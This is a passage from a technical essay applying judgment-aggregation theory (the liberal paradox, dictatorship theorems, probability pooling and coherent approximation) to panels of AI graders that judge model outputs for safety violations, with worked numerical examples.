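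Sen's result follows from Dietrich and List's theorem if the claims on the agenda are comparisons, such as "x is better than y". A set of comparisons is inconsistent if no ranking satisfies all of them, for example because they form a cycle. Suppose we start with "x is better than y" and "z is better than v", with four different options, and let Y contain "y is better than z" and "v is better than x". The four comparisons form a cycle, but removing either of the original two breaks it. If the original two share one option, one more comparison completes a cycle, although we may first have to reverse one of the original two. The agenda is therefore connected, so the theorem applies.

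In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Lewd and Prude. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Each has the right to decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. Society must therefore rank "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads", and "nobody reads" above "Prude reads". But both of them rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", which completes a cycle.

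Graders that rank answers can produce the same cycle. Suppose grader 1 has the final say on x against y, and grader 2 has it on y against z. Grader 1 ranks the answers z, x, y from best to worst, and grader 2 ranks them y, z, x. The panel then places x above y because grader 1 does, and y above z because grader 2 does. Both graders place z above x, so the panel does too, which leaves it with no best answer to release.

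### The same conflict with probabilities

Probabilities soften the conflict but do not remove it. If grader 1 fixes the probability of a and grader 2 fixes that of c, the probability of b must satisfy

P(b) ≥ P(a) + P(c) − 1

and cannot exceed either P(a) or P(c). A shared judgement about b causes no trouble if it lies within these limits. Suppose that each grader gives its own claim a probability of 0.5, the other's claim 0.1, and b 0.05. The lower limit is then 0, and the panel can accept 0.05. If each grader instead gives its own claim 0.8 and leaves the other figures unchanged, P(b) must be at least 0.6, although both graders still put it at 0.05.

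Herzberg (2014), in *Respect for experts or respect for unanimity?*, extended the liberal paradox to the pooling of probabilities. He also discussed avoiding it by excluding combinations of judgements in which rights could conflict, or by choosing an agenda whose issues are not all interdependent. The journal version, *Respect for experts vs. respect for unanimity* (2017), has a corrigendum from 2021, so anyone who relies on the general theorem should use the corrected text. The example above doesn't depend on that theorem, since it needs only the laws of probability.

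### Graders that defer or abstain

Dietrich and List found that the conflict disappears if a single grader defers to the experts, meaning that it adopts each expert's verdict on that expert's own claims. If grader 2 adopts grader 1's verdict on a, it accepts both a and c, so it must also accept b. The graders then no longer unanimously reject b.

The panel can adopt all the verdicts of the deferring grader. These verdicts are consistent because that grader is consistent, they match each expert's verdicts on that expert's own claims, and they include every verdict on which all the graders agree. This works however much the other graders disagree.

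An evaluator could try to make another grader defer to the experts by adding their verdicts to its prompt and telling it to treat them as settled. But this discards the grader's own opinion on those claims, which may be useful, and the grader might not follow the instruction. A consistent grader also cannot defer to two experts who contradict each other. In the running example, an answer has only one main fault, so the experts contradict each other if the privacy expert names a privacy breach and the medical expert names harmful advice. The assumption that some grader defers to both experts excludes such cases.

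A grader can also abstain on claims that belong to other experts. Dietrich and List's definition requires a grader's verdicts to be compatible with anything the other experts might decide, so the grader often has to abstain on the conclusion too. If grader 1 accepts a, it cannot reject b, because that would commit it to rejecting c. If it rejects a, it can reject b, because there is no violation whatever grader 2 decides about c.

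One abstaining grader is again enough. The panel starts with that grader's verdicts and adds the other experts' verdicts on their own claims. If grader 1 accepts only a, and grader 2 accepts c but rejects a and b, the panel accepts a and c and can deduce b. Accepting b doesn't violate unanimity, because grader 1 has given no verdict on b.

This works only if the experts' rights are consistent, meaning that no permitted combination of their verdicts produces a contradiction. If an evaluator appointed a third expert for b and asked each grader only about its own claim, the graders could contradict one another by answering "yes" to a, "yes" to c and "no" to b, even though no two of them had judged the same claim. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out that the paradox also occurs when only one expert, or one group of experts, decides each issue, and that researchers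 do not yet have a clear way of handling such agendas. Here the evaluator can avoid the contradiction by deducing b from a and c instead of assigning it to a specialist.

The remaining option is to give experts rights only over claims that are not conditionally dependent. Dietrich and List prove that these rights, and no others, are compatible with unanimity for every combination of judgements. If b is not on the agenda, a and c are unconnected and each can have its own expert. But the developer still has to decide whether to release the output, and will presumably do so by combining the verdicts on a and c. Both graders would still reject b if asked, and removing it from the agenda does not show whether they would be right.

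Dietrich and List compare having unconnected rights to living alone on separate islands, and think few real decisions are like this. Separate checks of an answer's spelling and its medical accuracy are closer to being unconnected, but only until the developer adds a summary verdict, as with category weights.

### Which rights can coexist

Kretz published an exact test for whether rights are compatible in 2021 and reprinted it in *Essays on Individual and Collective Decision Making* (2024). In his framework, a group has a right to a claim if the panel must accept that claim whenever all the group's members do. A right to a claim need not include a right to its negation. The unanimity principle gives the whole panel a right to every claim.

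A set of claims is minimally inconsistent if it is inconsistent but becomes consistent when we remove any one claim. For each claim in such a set, we choose a group of graders that has a right to it. The rights are compatible if and only if the chosen groups have at least one grader in common for every minimally inconsistent set and every choice of groups.

Suppose that the groups have no common member. Each grader is then outside at least one group, and can consistently accept every claim in the set except that group's, because the set is minimally inconsistent. Every group then unanimously accepts its own claim, so the panel must accept the whole set, which is inconsistent. If the groups do have a common member, they cannot all accept their own claims at once, because that grader would have to accept an inconsistent set.

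In the example, the set {a, c, not b} is minimally inconsistent. Grader 1 has the right to a, grader 2 has the right to c, and the two together have the right to "not b". No grader belongs to all three groups that hold these rights, so the rights are incompatible. If the panel needs both graders' agreement to accept c, grader 1 belongs to all three groups and the rights become compatible.

#### Rights in one direction

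Under Kretz's test, it also matters whether a specialist can raise an alarm or dismiss one. Suppose grader 1 can force the panel to accept "not a", and grader 2 can force it to accept "not c", but neither can force the opposite verdict. Apart from a claim and its own negation, the only minimally inconsistent sets are {a, c, not b}, {not a, b} and {not c, b}, and in each of these the groups now have a common member.

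A simple rule respects these rights. The panel accepts a only if both graders do, accepts c only if both do, and deduces its verdict on b from those two verdicts. If both graders reject b, each rejects either a or c, so the panel also rejects b. Either specialist can clear an output alone, but establishing a violation takes both, so one mistaken "no" is enough to let a harmful output through.

The pattern reverses for "any violation", provided that an output can have several faults at once. The privacy expert can have the right to establish a privacy breach, and the medical expert the right to establish harmful advice, without overruling a unanimous panel. An expert that reports a fault must also judge that there is a violation, so the panel cannot be unanimous that there is none. But if both experts have the right to rule out the fault in their own category, they can overrule a unanimous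 panel. If each rules out its own fault but reports the other's, both judge that there is a violation, yet the panel finds neither kind.

A developer can therefore let specialists raise alarms on a list of separate faults, but not if the faults exclude each other, as the main faults in the running example do. In that case, the two experts could name different main faults, and their rights would conflict even without the unanimity principle.

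#### Overlapping teams

Teams can have compatible rights if they share a member. In a panel of five, graders 1, 2 and 3 might decide a when they all agree, and graders 3, 4 and 5 might decide c when they all agree. Grader 3 belongs to both teams and to the whole panel, so this arrangement passes the test. It fails if each team decides by majority, because graders 1 and 2 can then force the panel to accept a, and graders 4 and 5 can force it to accept c.

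Rights can also conflict when every pair of groups overlaps. Kretz gives the example of a hiring committee made up of human resources, sales and research. The job requires sales experience, technical expertise and communication skills, but each of the three candidates has only two of these. Human resources and sales can jointly insist on sales experience, human resources and research on technical expertise, and sales and research on communication skills. If each department votes for a different candidate, every pair of departments can find a qualification that their two candidates share, and the committee must demand all three, which no candidate has. The rights would be compatible if insisting on one of the qualifications took the whole committee, because one department would then belong to all three groups.

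#### Why a separate vote brings unanimity back

An evaluator who gives up unanimity can keep both expert rights by deducing b from the experts' verdicts, but not while holding an ordinary separate vote on b. Suppose the rule satisfies event-wise independence, the panel sometimes rejects b, and extra "no" votes never turn a rejection into an acceptance. The panel must then reject b whenever every grader does, because support for "no" is at its maximum. This is the unanimity requirement that produced the contradiction. Giving up unanimity therefore means giving up event-wise independence for b as well, at least under any rule that responds sensibly to extra votes.

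### Whether the experts or the unanimous panel should prevail

Dietrich and List regard the choice between liberal rights and unanimity as a question of values, such as how much individual liberty matters. For expert rights, the question is factual, because the claims are true or false and one rule may be right more often than the other. Dietrich and List leave the answer open, since it depends on how competent the experts and non-experts are and on whether their errors are related. A simple model shows how much the answer depends on these facts.

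Suppose that a and c are independent and that each is true of half of all outputs. Each grader is right 90% of the time on its own claim and 60% of the time on the other's, and all errors are independent. Grader 1's "yes" multiplies the odds of a by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and grader 2's "no" multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. The odds of a are therefore 6 to 1, a probability of 6/7. By symmetry, c has the same probability. The probability of a violation is (6/7)² ≈ 0.735, so the unanimous rejection is probably wrong.

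| Reliability of each expert on its own claim | Probability of a, and of c | Probability of b | More likely to be right about b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.37 | Unanimous panel |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.53 | Experts |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.73 | Experts |

The switch occurs at a reliability of about 0.78. An expert has to be much more reliable than a coin toss to justify overruling the panel, because b requires both experts to be right.

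The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement on a conclusion among people who disagree about the reasons. The graders' rejection of b fits this description, with each grader rejecting b because of a claim on which the other is the expert. The unanimous ranking that specialist weights can reverse on a benchmark fits it too.

The reasons for a verdict can matter more than the number of graders who share it. If the experts are right 90% of the time and we know only that both graders reject b, the probability of a violation is about 0.09. Once we learn that each expert accepts its own claim, it rises to 0.73. Now suppose four more graders, each right 60% of the time on both claims, also reject b. If two of them give the same verdicts as grader 1 and the other two the same as grader 2, their votes cancel out on each claim, and the probability stays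 at 0.73 even though six graders reject b. The larger panel deserves more trust only if the added graders also agree on the reasons. If all four reject both a and c, the probability falls to 0.29.

To allow for this problem, Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, weaken a principle that respects agreement even when some of the people involved have reserved judgement. The original principle leads to a dictatorial rule in most cases when a society combines its members' tastes. The weaker version no longer protects spurious unanimity, and they use it to derive rules for combining beliefs under which society does not discard any combination of plausible starting beliefs. A grading panel could make a similar exception by treating a unanimous verdict as binding only when the graders also agree on the claims that support it.

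#### The case for unanimity

Unanimous verdicts are still usually right. In the model with 90% reliable experts, both graders reject b on 58% of outputs and are right in about 91% of those cases. Unanimous rejection conflicts with expert rights on only 4.4% of outputs. Always following the experts gives the correct verdict on b 90.5% of the time, compared with 88.4% if the unanimous rejection prevails. With 70% reliable experts, following the unanimous rejection raises accuracy from 74.5% to 75.9%. The choice between the two rules changes overall accuracy by only one or two points, although the affected outputs may be important.

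The assumption that half of all requests are malicious also favours the experts. If 10% are malicious, the same verdicts give probabilities of 0.4 for c and 0.34 for b, so the panel is right to reject b even though the experts are 90% reliable. With the prior for a still at 0.5, the experts should prevail only if at least about 19% of requests are malicious.

The model also assumes that the graders know nothing about b beyond what they know about a and c. But a grader might recognise that an exchange as a whole is harmless without being able to say which part makes it harmless. Suppose the evaluator asks about b in a separate prompt, and each grader's answer provides independent evidence. If these answers are right 70% of the time, two rejections reduce the probability of a violation from 0.73 to 0.34. An accuracy of about 62% is enough to reduce it to 0.5. This is a good reason to respect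 unanimity about b, but the evaluator would have to show that the separate answers add new evidence and don't just repeat the graders' views on a and c.

Correlated errors, however, strengthen the case for deferring to the experts here. When the two graders disagree about a, exactly one of them must be wrong. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the other grader shares many of the expert's errors, and shared errors produce no disagreement. Suppose the graders' errors on each claim have a correlation of 0.2, while errors on different claims remain independent. The probability of a then rises from 0.86 to 0.92, and that of b from 0.73 to 0.84. AI graders' errors often coincide, so an expert's verdict in a disagreement deserves more trust than it would if their errors were independent.

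#### The cost of each mistake

The two rules also make different mistakes. When the experts are 90% reliable, following them identifies 81% of true violations, while letting the unanimous rejection prevail identifies 68%. On outputs where only one of a and c is true, following the experts is right 91% of the time and the unanimous rule 93%. Kretz found a similar pattern for majority votes by independent voters when a conclusion requires two premises. Voting on the premises was more reliable when both were true, and voting directly on the conclusion was more reliable when at least one was false.

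A developer who cares more about missed violations than false alarms should therefore favour the experts. If a missed violation is three times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should hold back any output whose probability of a violation exceeds 0.25. In the model with equal priors, that probability is above 0.25 whenever the experts are more reliable on their own claims than the non-experts are. Even experts who are 70% reliable should then override a unanimous rejection.

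A panel can make the expert rights conditional instead of applying one principle to every case. Dietrich and List mention a proposal by Dowding and van Hees that rights may yield to other considerations, with a threshold that differs between rights and contexts. An evaluator could use the model to set such a threshold, and let a unanimous rejection prevail unless both experts have a reliability above 0.78. But 50 labels would be too few for this, because an expert with a measured reliability of 0.78 could plausibly have a true reliability of 0.7, where the unanimous panel should prevail, or 0.85, where the experts should.

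## When the requirements leave a single grader in charge

Some combinations of reasonable requirements go further than expert rights and leave one grader to decide every claim, although none of the requirements explicitly calls for a dictator. This can happen when a panel gives yes/no verdicts claim by claim, when pooling before and after new information must give the same result, or when the pool must preserve every independence on which the graders agree.

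### Majority verdicts that contradict one another

Suppose three graders now vote on operational detail (a), malicious intent (c) and violation (b), where b again means a and c together.

| | a: operational detail | c: malicious request | b: violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grader 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Grader 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each grader is consistent, but the panel accepts a and c while rejecting the conclusion that follows from them. This is called the discursive dilemma or the doctrinal paradox, and it can occur without experts or unequal weights.

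Alternatives to majority voting are also limited. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, and Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations*, independently showed that any rule meeting four requirements is a dictatorship on the many agendas whose claims are sufficiently interconnected. The rule must handle every combination of consistent, complete verdicts, always return consistent, complete verdicts, and satisfy event-wise independence and the unanimity principle.

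The running example, in which exactly one of V, M and N is true, is interconnected enough for the result to apply, and the proof for it is short. A group of graders is "winning" for a claim if the panel accepts the claim when exactly the graders in that group accept it. Event-wise independence ensures that the panel's verdict on a claim depends only on which graders accept that claim.

Suppose the graders in group S accept V and all the others accept M. Nobody accepts N, so by unanimity the panel rejects it and must accept exactly one of V and M. S therefore wins for V exactly when the other graders do not win for M. If S accepts N instead of V, the same reasoning shows that S wins for N exactly when the others do not win for M. So S wins for V exactly when it wins for N, and by symmetry the same groups win for all three claims. It follows that for any group, either that group or the remaining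 graders win, but not both.

Suppose we split a winning group into two parts, and one part accepts V, the other M, and everyone outside the group N. The panel must accept exactly one claim, and the outsiders don't win, so exactly one of the two parts wins. The whole panel wins by unanimity, so we can start there and keep splitting the winning part until one grader is left. Every group that contains this grader must also win. If one didn't, the graders outside it would win. The panel would then have to accept both V and M when the single grader chose V, the outsiders chose M and everyone else chose N, but it can accept only one claim. The panel therefore always adopts that grader's verdict.

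Event-wise independence is the main reason the requirements leave a single grader in charge. Without it, the panel could adopt the fault with the most votes, although the verdict on each fault would then depend on how the graders voted on the others. In a panel of seven, three votes for V would win if the other four graders split evenly between M and N, but would lose if all four chose M.

### Which agendas lead to a dictator

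The theorem requires the agenda to be path-connected, meaning that a chain of conditional entailments leads from every claim to every other. The agenda must also contain a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we negate two of its members. The running example satisfies this second condition because V and M cannot both be true, but "not V" and "not M" can. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2013) states both the theorem and its converse, that if a finite agenda fails either condition and the panel has at least three members, some rule meets all the requirements without a dictator.

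Comparisons between three or more answers satisfy both conditions. Arrow's theorem for strict rankings is therefore a special case, and a panel that ranks answers by voting on each pair separately must either have a dictator or sometimes produce cycles.

The second condition fails only when every link between the claims just fixes whether the number of true claims in some group is odd or even. Suppose a panel judges whether version 1 of a model leaks data, whether version 2 does, and whether exactly one of them does. The number of true claims is always even. Three graders can get consistent verdicts by accepting a claim whenever an odd number of them accept it, but the panel then rejects any claim that exactly two of them accept. Dokow and Holzman prove that such parity rules are the only alternative to a dictator on path-connected agendas of this kind, and they consider these rules unattractive.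 Nehring and Puppe had already proved that path-connectedness alone leads to a dictator if extra support must never turn an acceptance into a rejection.

The agenda of a, c and b is not path-connected. Rejecting a implies rejecting b, and rejecting b while accepting c implies rejecting a. Dokow and Holzman list all ten such links, and none leads from a "no" to a "yes", so no chain can lead from "not a" back to a.

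A rule without a dictator is still possible on this agenda. The evaluator picks a fixed subgroup of graders, and the panel accepts a claim only if every member of the subgroup does. All the members accept b exactly when they all accept both a and c, so the panel's verdicts are always consistent. Dietrich and List call such rules oligarchic. They are biased towards "no". If three members each recognise 90% of violations and their errors are independent, the panel recognises only 73%.

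The subgroup must be the same for every claim, so the conjunction agenda allows an oligarchy but not specialists whose votes count only on some claims. Suppose grader 1 belongs to the subgroup for a but not to the one for c, and all the other graders accept everything. If grader 1 accepts a and rejects c, the panel accepts both and therefore b. If grader 1 rejects a and accepts c, the panel rejects a and therefore b. Grader 1 rejects b in both cases, so the votes on b are the same but the panel's verdicts differ, and event-wise independence fails.

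Dietrich and List show that if the panel must use the same criterion for every claim and its negation, giving up unanimity adds only inverse dictatorships, in which the panel always adopts the opposite of one grader's verdicts. The stronger requirement of a single criterion also rules out oligarchies on the agenda of a, c and b, because oligarchies treat "yes" and "no" differently. *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity* (2025) extends Dokow and Holzman's classification to rules that need not respect unanimity.

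### Why weighted majorities do not help

A weighted majority vote satisfies event-wise independence even if each claim has its own weights. In the running example, it must therefore have a dictator or produce inconsistent verdicts for some combination of votes.

The theorem does not cover the agenda of a, c and b, but weighted majorities with common weights fail there too. If ties cannot occur and every grader has less than half of the total weight, we can divide the graders into three groups that each have less than half. Let the first group accept both a and c, the second only a, and the third only c. Two groups support a and two support c, so both claims pass, but b fails because only the first group supports it. This can be avoided only if one grader has more than half of the weight, which makes that grader a dictator, like the best of Abramowitz and Mattei's five experts.

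Raising the acceptance threshold removes the contradiction but can leave claims undecided. Suppose the panel accepts a claim only if graders with more than two-thirds of the weight accept it. If the panel accepted a, c and "not b", the graders who reject each claim would have less than a third of the weight. At least one grader would then have to accept all three, which no consistent grader can do. But in the table above, no claim or negation has more than two-thirds support, so the panel would return no verdict.

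### From probabilities back to verdicts

Similar requirements lead to averaging when graders give probabilities instead of verdicts. Dietrich and List proved in their 2017 paper that the agendas that force linear pooling of probabilities correspond to those that force dictatorship for verdicts. The proof for the running example suggests why. If we assign 1 to each winning group and 0 to each losing one, then whenever a group splits in two, its number is the sum of its parts' numbers. A group's weight in a linear pool is likewise the sum of its members' weights. The whole panel's weights sum to 1 in both cases. The evaluator can divide this total among the graders when pooling probabilities, but each grader's weight must be 0 or 1 when pooling verdicts, so one grader gets all the weight.

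A developer who turns coherent probabilities into verdicts brings the inconsistency back. In the running example, the equal-weight pool assigns a probability of 0.4 to V and 0.3 to each of M and N. If the panel accepts every claim above 0.5 and rejects the rest, it rejects all three, although one must be true. It also accepts "any violation" at 0.7 while rejecting both kinds of violation. The same thing happens in the discursive dilemma if we treat each "yes" as a probability of 1 and each "no" as 0. The equal-weight pool then assigns 2/3 to each of a and c and 1/3 to b, which is coherent, but a threshold of 0.5 turns these probabilities into the contradictory majority verdicts.

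A higher threshold causes a different problem. If the panel accepts only claims above two-thirds, it accepts "any violation" and "not M", both at 0.7, and gives no verdict on V. But the two accepted claims together imply V. If the panel drew that inference, it would accept that there was a privacy breach even though it thinks there probably wasn't one.

The developer can avoid these problems by keeping the probabilities and setting thresholds for actions instead of claims. For example, the developer might hold back any answer with a violation probability above 0.5 and alert the privacy team when the probability of V exceeds 0.3. Both rules apply to this answer, and nobody has to decide whether the panel "accepts" V.

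### Median against mean in a legal benchmark

The choice between voting and averaging can change scores noticeably in practice. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models as lawyers by having each one interview simulated clients and write legal memos. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the results, mostly by deciding whether they met specific criteria, and each score was a share of such decisions. The panel's score was the median of the three graders' scores. If one grader came from the same developer as the lawyer model, the panel's score was the mean of the other two.

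Zhang and colleagues compared the median with the mean on scores from three graders. They report 168,383 scores, but their counts for the separate metrics add up to 195,451. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median and mean differed by an average of 0.035 to 0.066, depending on the metric. The average difference was largest for whether the memo addressed the right legal issues, where 51.3% of scores differed by more than 0.05. For whether the lawyer asked the right questions, 50.3% did. These two metrics require the most professional judgement. The largest difference for any score was 0.333, which occurs when two graders give 1 and the third gives 0, making the median 1 and the mean 0.667.

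These differences are in individual scores and may partly cancel out in a model's average. The comparison does not show whether the ranking of models would change, or which rule is closer to the marks of human experts. But the top two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, differed by only 0.016 on the main measure of legal reasoning, so even a small net effect could matter.

Zhang and colleagues defend the median as the counterpart of majority voting for scores built from yes/no decisions. However, taking the median of the graders' scores can give a different result from voting on each criterion. Suppose three graders judge three criteria, and each considers a different pair satisfied. Every grader gives a score of 2/3, so the median and the mean are also 2/3. But two of the three graders consider each criterion satisfied, so a majority vote on each would give a score of 1.

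The median can also make probabilities incoherent. If a third grader joins the running example and gives V, M and N probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the medians are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, which sum to 0.7 instead of 1.

### When the panel learns something new

Linear pooling keeps probabilities coherent at any one moment, but the result can depend on whether the evaluator pools before or after revising them for new information. Suppose a doctor reviews the answer in the running example and rules out harmful medical advice (M). The evaluator can tell the graders and pool their revised probabilities, or pool first and then revise the pooled probabilities. Either way, the revised probability of V is its old probability divided by the old probability of "not M".

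| | Probability of V before | Probability of "not M" before | Probability of V after learning "not M" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.667 |
| Grader 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.400 |
| Graders update first, then equal-weight pool | | | 0.533 |
| Equal-weight pool first, then update | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.571 |

A developer who holds back answers with a privacy probability above 0.55 would release this answer under one procedure and hold it back under the other.

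The results differ because updating the pool also changes the graders' weights. If the panel learns E, grader i's new weight is

w_i p_i(E) / (sum over j of w_j p_j(E)).

Grader 1 gave "not M" a probability of 0.9 and grader 2 gave it 0.5, so the equal weights become 0.64 and 0.36. With these new weights, the graders' revised probabilities of 0.667 and 0.4 average to 0.571.

Statisticians call a pooling rule externally Bayesian if pooling and updating can be done in either order with the same result. Pennock and Wellman report a theorem, published by Christian Genest in 1984, that any rule satisfying this requirement, unanimity and the marginalisation property must have a dictator. Linear pools satisfy unanimity and marginalisation, so they commute with updating only if one grader has all the weight.

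For linear pools, a single case proves the point. Let grader i give V a probability of 0.9 and M 0.1, and let every other grader give M and N 0.5 each. After learning "not M", grader i is certain of V and the others are certain of N. If the graders update first, the pooled probability of V is w_i. If the panel pools first, it is

0.9w_i / (0.9w_i + 0.5(1 − w_i)),

which is larger than w_i unless w_i is 0 or 1. If neither order may ever change the result, every weight must be 0 or 1.

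Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, derives a dictatorship for a wider class of rules, including rules that respond to disagreement with caution, but argues that the order of pooling and updating should sometimes matter. Suppose Alice gives a probability of 0.9 to no disease outbreak and 0.1 to a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When both learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who sees only these revised opinions might reasonably give each possibility 0.5. But someone who saw the original opinions knows that Alice considered an outbreak unlikely and has reason to trust her less. Pooling the original opinions with equal weights before updating takes this into account and gives a mild outbreak a probability of only 0.09.

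This is a good reason to reject the requirement, but it favours pooling first only if success on one question indicates reliability on another. In the running example, ruling out harmful medical advice raises grader 1's weight on privacy from 0.5 to 0.64, because grader 1 was less inclined to suspect it. If the graders' skills are specific to categories, a result about medicine is weak evidence of their reliability on privacy. If the graders update first, the medical result leaves their weights on privacy unchanged, but they must revise their probabilities correctly when the evaluator adds the new fact to their prompts.

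#### When the order makes no difference

The conflict disappears if the graders already agree on the probability of the claim they learn. Gordienko and colleagues prove that linear pooling then commutes with updating. The claim has that same probability in the pool, so each update divides by the same number, and dividing before or after averaging gives the same result.

Both graders in the running example give "any violation" a probability of 0.7. After they learn that there is a violation, grader 1's probability of V becomes 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 and grader 2's becomes 0.2/0.7 = 0.286, which average 0.571. Pooling first and then updating gives 0.4/0.7, which is also 0.571. Yang defends a weaker requirement, that the order of pooling and updating must not matter if the experts agree on the probability of every outcome that the new information rules out. In that case, the information gives no reason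 to trust one expert more than another.

Graders rarely agree exactly on the probability of the learned claim, but approximate agreement is often sufficient. If two equally weighted graders give the claim probabilities of 0.70 and 0.75, pooling before updating on it changes their weights only to 0.48 and 0.52.

When the panel learns several facts in turn, the graders must also agree on how likely those facts are to be true together. Suppose both graders give a and c a probability of 0.5 each, but one gives "a and c" 0.4 and the other gives it 0.1. After they learn a, their probabilities for c are 0.8 and 0.2, so the order matters if they then learn c. Gordienko and colleagues therefore require that joining any shared claims with "and" produces another shared claim, so that the graders still agree on the shared claims after each update.

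#### Pooling a chain of questions

An evaluator can run into the same conflict when they break a judgement into steps, even if they learn nothing new. Suppose the panel first estimates how likely a request is to be malicious, and then how likely the answer is to give operational detail if the request is malicious and if it is not. If the evaluator averages the graders' estimates separately at each step, the result depends on which question comes first.

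Figures from an example by Pennock and Wellman illustrate this. One grader puts the probability that a request is malicious at 0.2, the probability of operational detail if it is malicious at 0.4, and the probability of operational detail if it is not at 0.6. The other grader's figures for the same three probabilities are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. The first two figures average 0.5 and 0.6, so the pooled probability of both a malicious request and operational detail is 0.30. If the panel asks about operational detail first, the same beliefs give 0.33. Averaging the graders' probabilities for the combined claim directly gives 0.36. Pennock and Wellman prove that every rule that pools step by step and respects unanimity has this problem unless it has a dictator. Evaluators who use such chains should therefore ask each grader for every probability in the chain and calculate that grader's overall probability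 before pooling.

### The demand to preserve independence

Pennock and Wellman's example, with pooled probabilities of 0.65 and 0.55, has already shown that linear pooling can destroy an independence on which all the graders agree. For two graders who each consider V and M independent, we can calculate the size of the effect:

P(V and M) − P(V)P(M) = w_1 w_2 (p_1(V) − p_2(V)) (p_1(M) − p_2(M)).

The difference is zero only if one grader has all the weight or the graders agree on at least one of the claims. It can be large. If one grader gives each fault a probability of 0.9, the other gives each 0.1, and the weights are equal, the pooled probability of each fault is 0.5. The pooled probability of both together is 0.41, compared with 0.25 if the faults were independent.

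Most other common rules have the same problem. In 1987, Genest and Wagner considered rules under which the ratio between the pooled probabilities of two outcomes depends only on the graders' probabilities for those two outcomes. This class includes weighted averages and most other common rules. When there are at least five outcomes, the only rules in this class that preserve every independence all the graders accept are dictatorships. For weighted averages, this is already true with four outcomes, such as the four combinations of two yes/no claims.

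Pennock and Wellman see this theorem as a strong argument against the requirement, which protects even independence between contrived combinations of claims. They therefore considered a weaker version that protects independence only between the basic claims. The weaker version allows a rule that ignores the graders and gives every outcome the same probability. But if unanimity is also required, only dictatorships again remain in the same class of rules.

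An evaluator may also have a positive reason to let the pool create dependence. If the evaluator does not know which grader is better calibrated, finding one fault is evidence for the grader that expected more faults, which makes the other fault more likely. In the example with 0.65 and 0.55, learning that the first claim is true raises the second grader's weight from 0.5 to 0.62 and the pooled probability of the second claim to 0.56. If the graders updated before pooling, the second claim's probability would stay at 0.55, because each grader considers the claims independent. The loss of independence is therefore another case in which pooling does not commute with updating, and the objection about category-specific skills applies here too.

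When the evaluator knows that two faults have unrelated causes, it is better to impose independence directly, by pooling each fault separately and multiplying the results. Suppose V and M are separate yes/no questions and the specialists keep their weights of 0.9, so that the pooled probabilities are 0.56 and 0.46. The probability of at least one fault is then 1 − 0.44 × 0.54 = 0.76. If each grader also treats the faults as independent, grader 1's figure is 0.64 and grader 2's is 0.60. The pooled figure is higher than both because each specialist assigns a fairly high probability to a fault in its own category.

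## Pooling methods that keep some category expertise

Under event-wise independence, an evaluator must give each grader the same weight on all connected claims. To give specialists more weight in their own categories, the evaluator can drop that requirement and let the pooled probability of one claim depend on the graders' judgements about others. In the running example, weights of 0.9 for the specialists on V and M and equal weights on N give pooled probabilities of 0.56, 0.46 and 0.30. These sum to 1.32, so the evaluator has to remove the excess of 0.32 or prevent it.

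### Rescaling the pooled figures

The simplest correction is to divide every figure by 1.32, which gives 0.424 for V, 0.348 for M and 0.227 for N. The result is coherent, but it gives "any violation" a probability of 0.773 when both graders assigned it 0.7.

Rescaling keeps the modest form of unanimity, because if the graders agree on everything, the category-weighted figures already sum to 1 and don't change. It loses the claim-by-claim form, and the pooled figure for a claim can be higher or lower than the one the graders agree on. If the two graders swap their judgements, the figures before rescaling are 0.24, 0.14 and 0.30. Rescaling raises them to 0.353, 0.206 and 0.441, which puts "any violation" at only 0.559. A developer who holds back answers when the pooled risk of a violation is above 0.6 would treat the two cases differently, even though both graders put that risk at 0.7 each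 time.

The developer could keep that shared judgement by rescaling only V and M until they sum to 0.7, which gives 0.384 and 0.316. If the graders disagreed about "any violation", the developer could first pool its probability using common weights. But this method preserves agreement on only that claim. If the graders agreed about V and disagreed about the rest, rescaling could still change V's probability.

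### Moving to the nearest coherent judgement

A more principled correction looks for the coherent probabilities that lie closest to the incoherent ones. With squared differences as the measure of distance, it minimises

(P(V) − 0.56)² + (P(M) − 0.46)² + (P(N) − 0.30)²

among probabilities that sum to 1. The solution subtracts a third of the excess from each figure and gives 0.453, 0.353 and 0.193. If this made a figure negative, the method would set it to 0 and spread the rest of the correction over the others.

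In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) prove that a unique nearest coherent judgement exists for a wide class of distance measures. They also restate a theorem by Predd and colleagues about proper scoring rules, which are penalties that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting its true probabilities. Each such rule has a matching distance, and moving incoherent figures to the nearest coherent ones under that distance lowers the penalty whatever turns out to be true.

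In the running example, suppose the penalty is the sum of squared errors on V, M and N. If the answer's main fault is a privacy breach (V), the penalty is 0.495 for the uncorrected figures and 0.461 for the corrected ones. The improvement is the same 0.034 if the truth is M or N. Rescaling does not guarantee an improvement. When the truth is V, its penalty is 0.505, which is worse than no correction. The theorem compares the corrected figures only with the uncorrected ones, so another pool can still have a lower penalty. If the answer has no fault, the nearest coherent judgement has a penalty of 0.98, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary equal-weight pool.

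#### Weights in the fit

The evaluator can also skip the category-weighted averages and fit coherent probabilities directly to what the graders said. Osherson and Vardi proposed this approach in 2006. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, discusses it under the name of the coherent approximation principle. With category-dependent weights, it minimises

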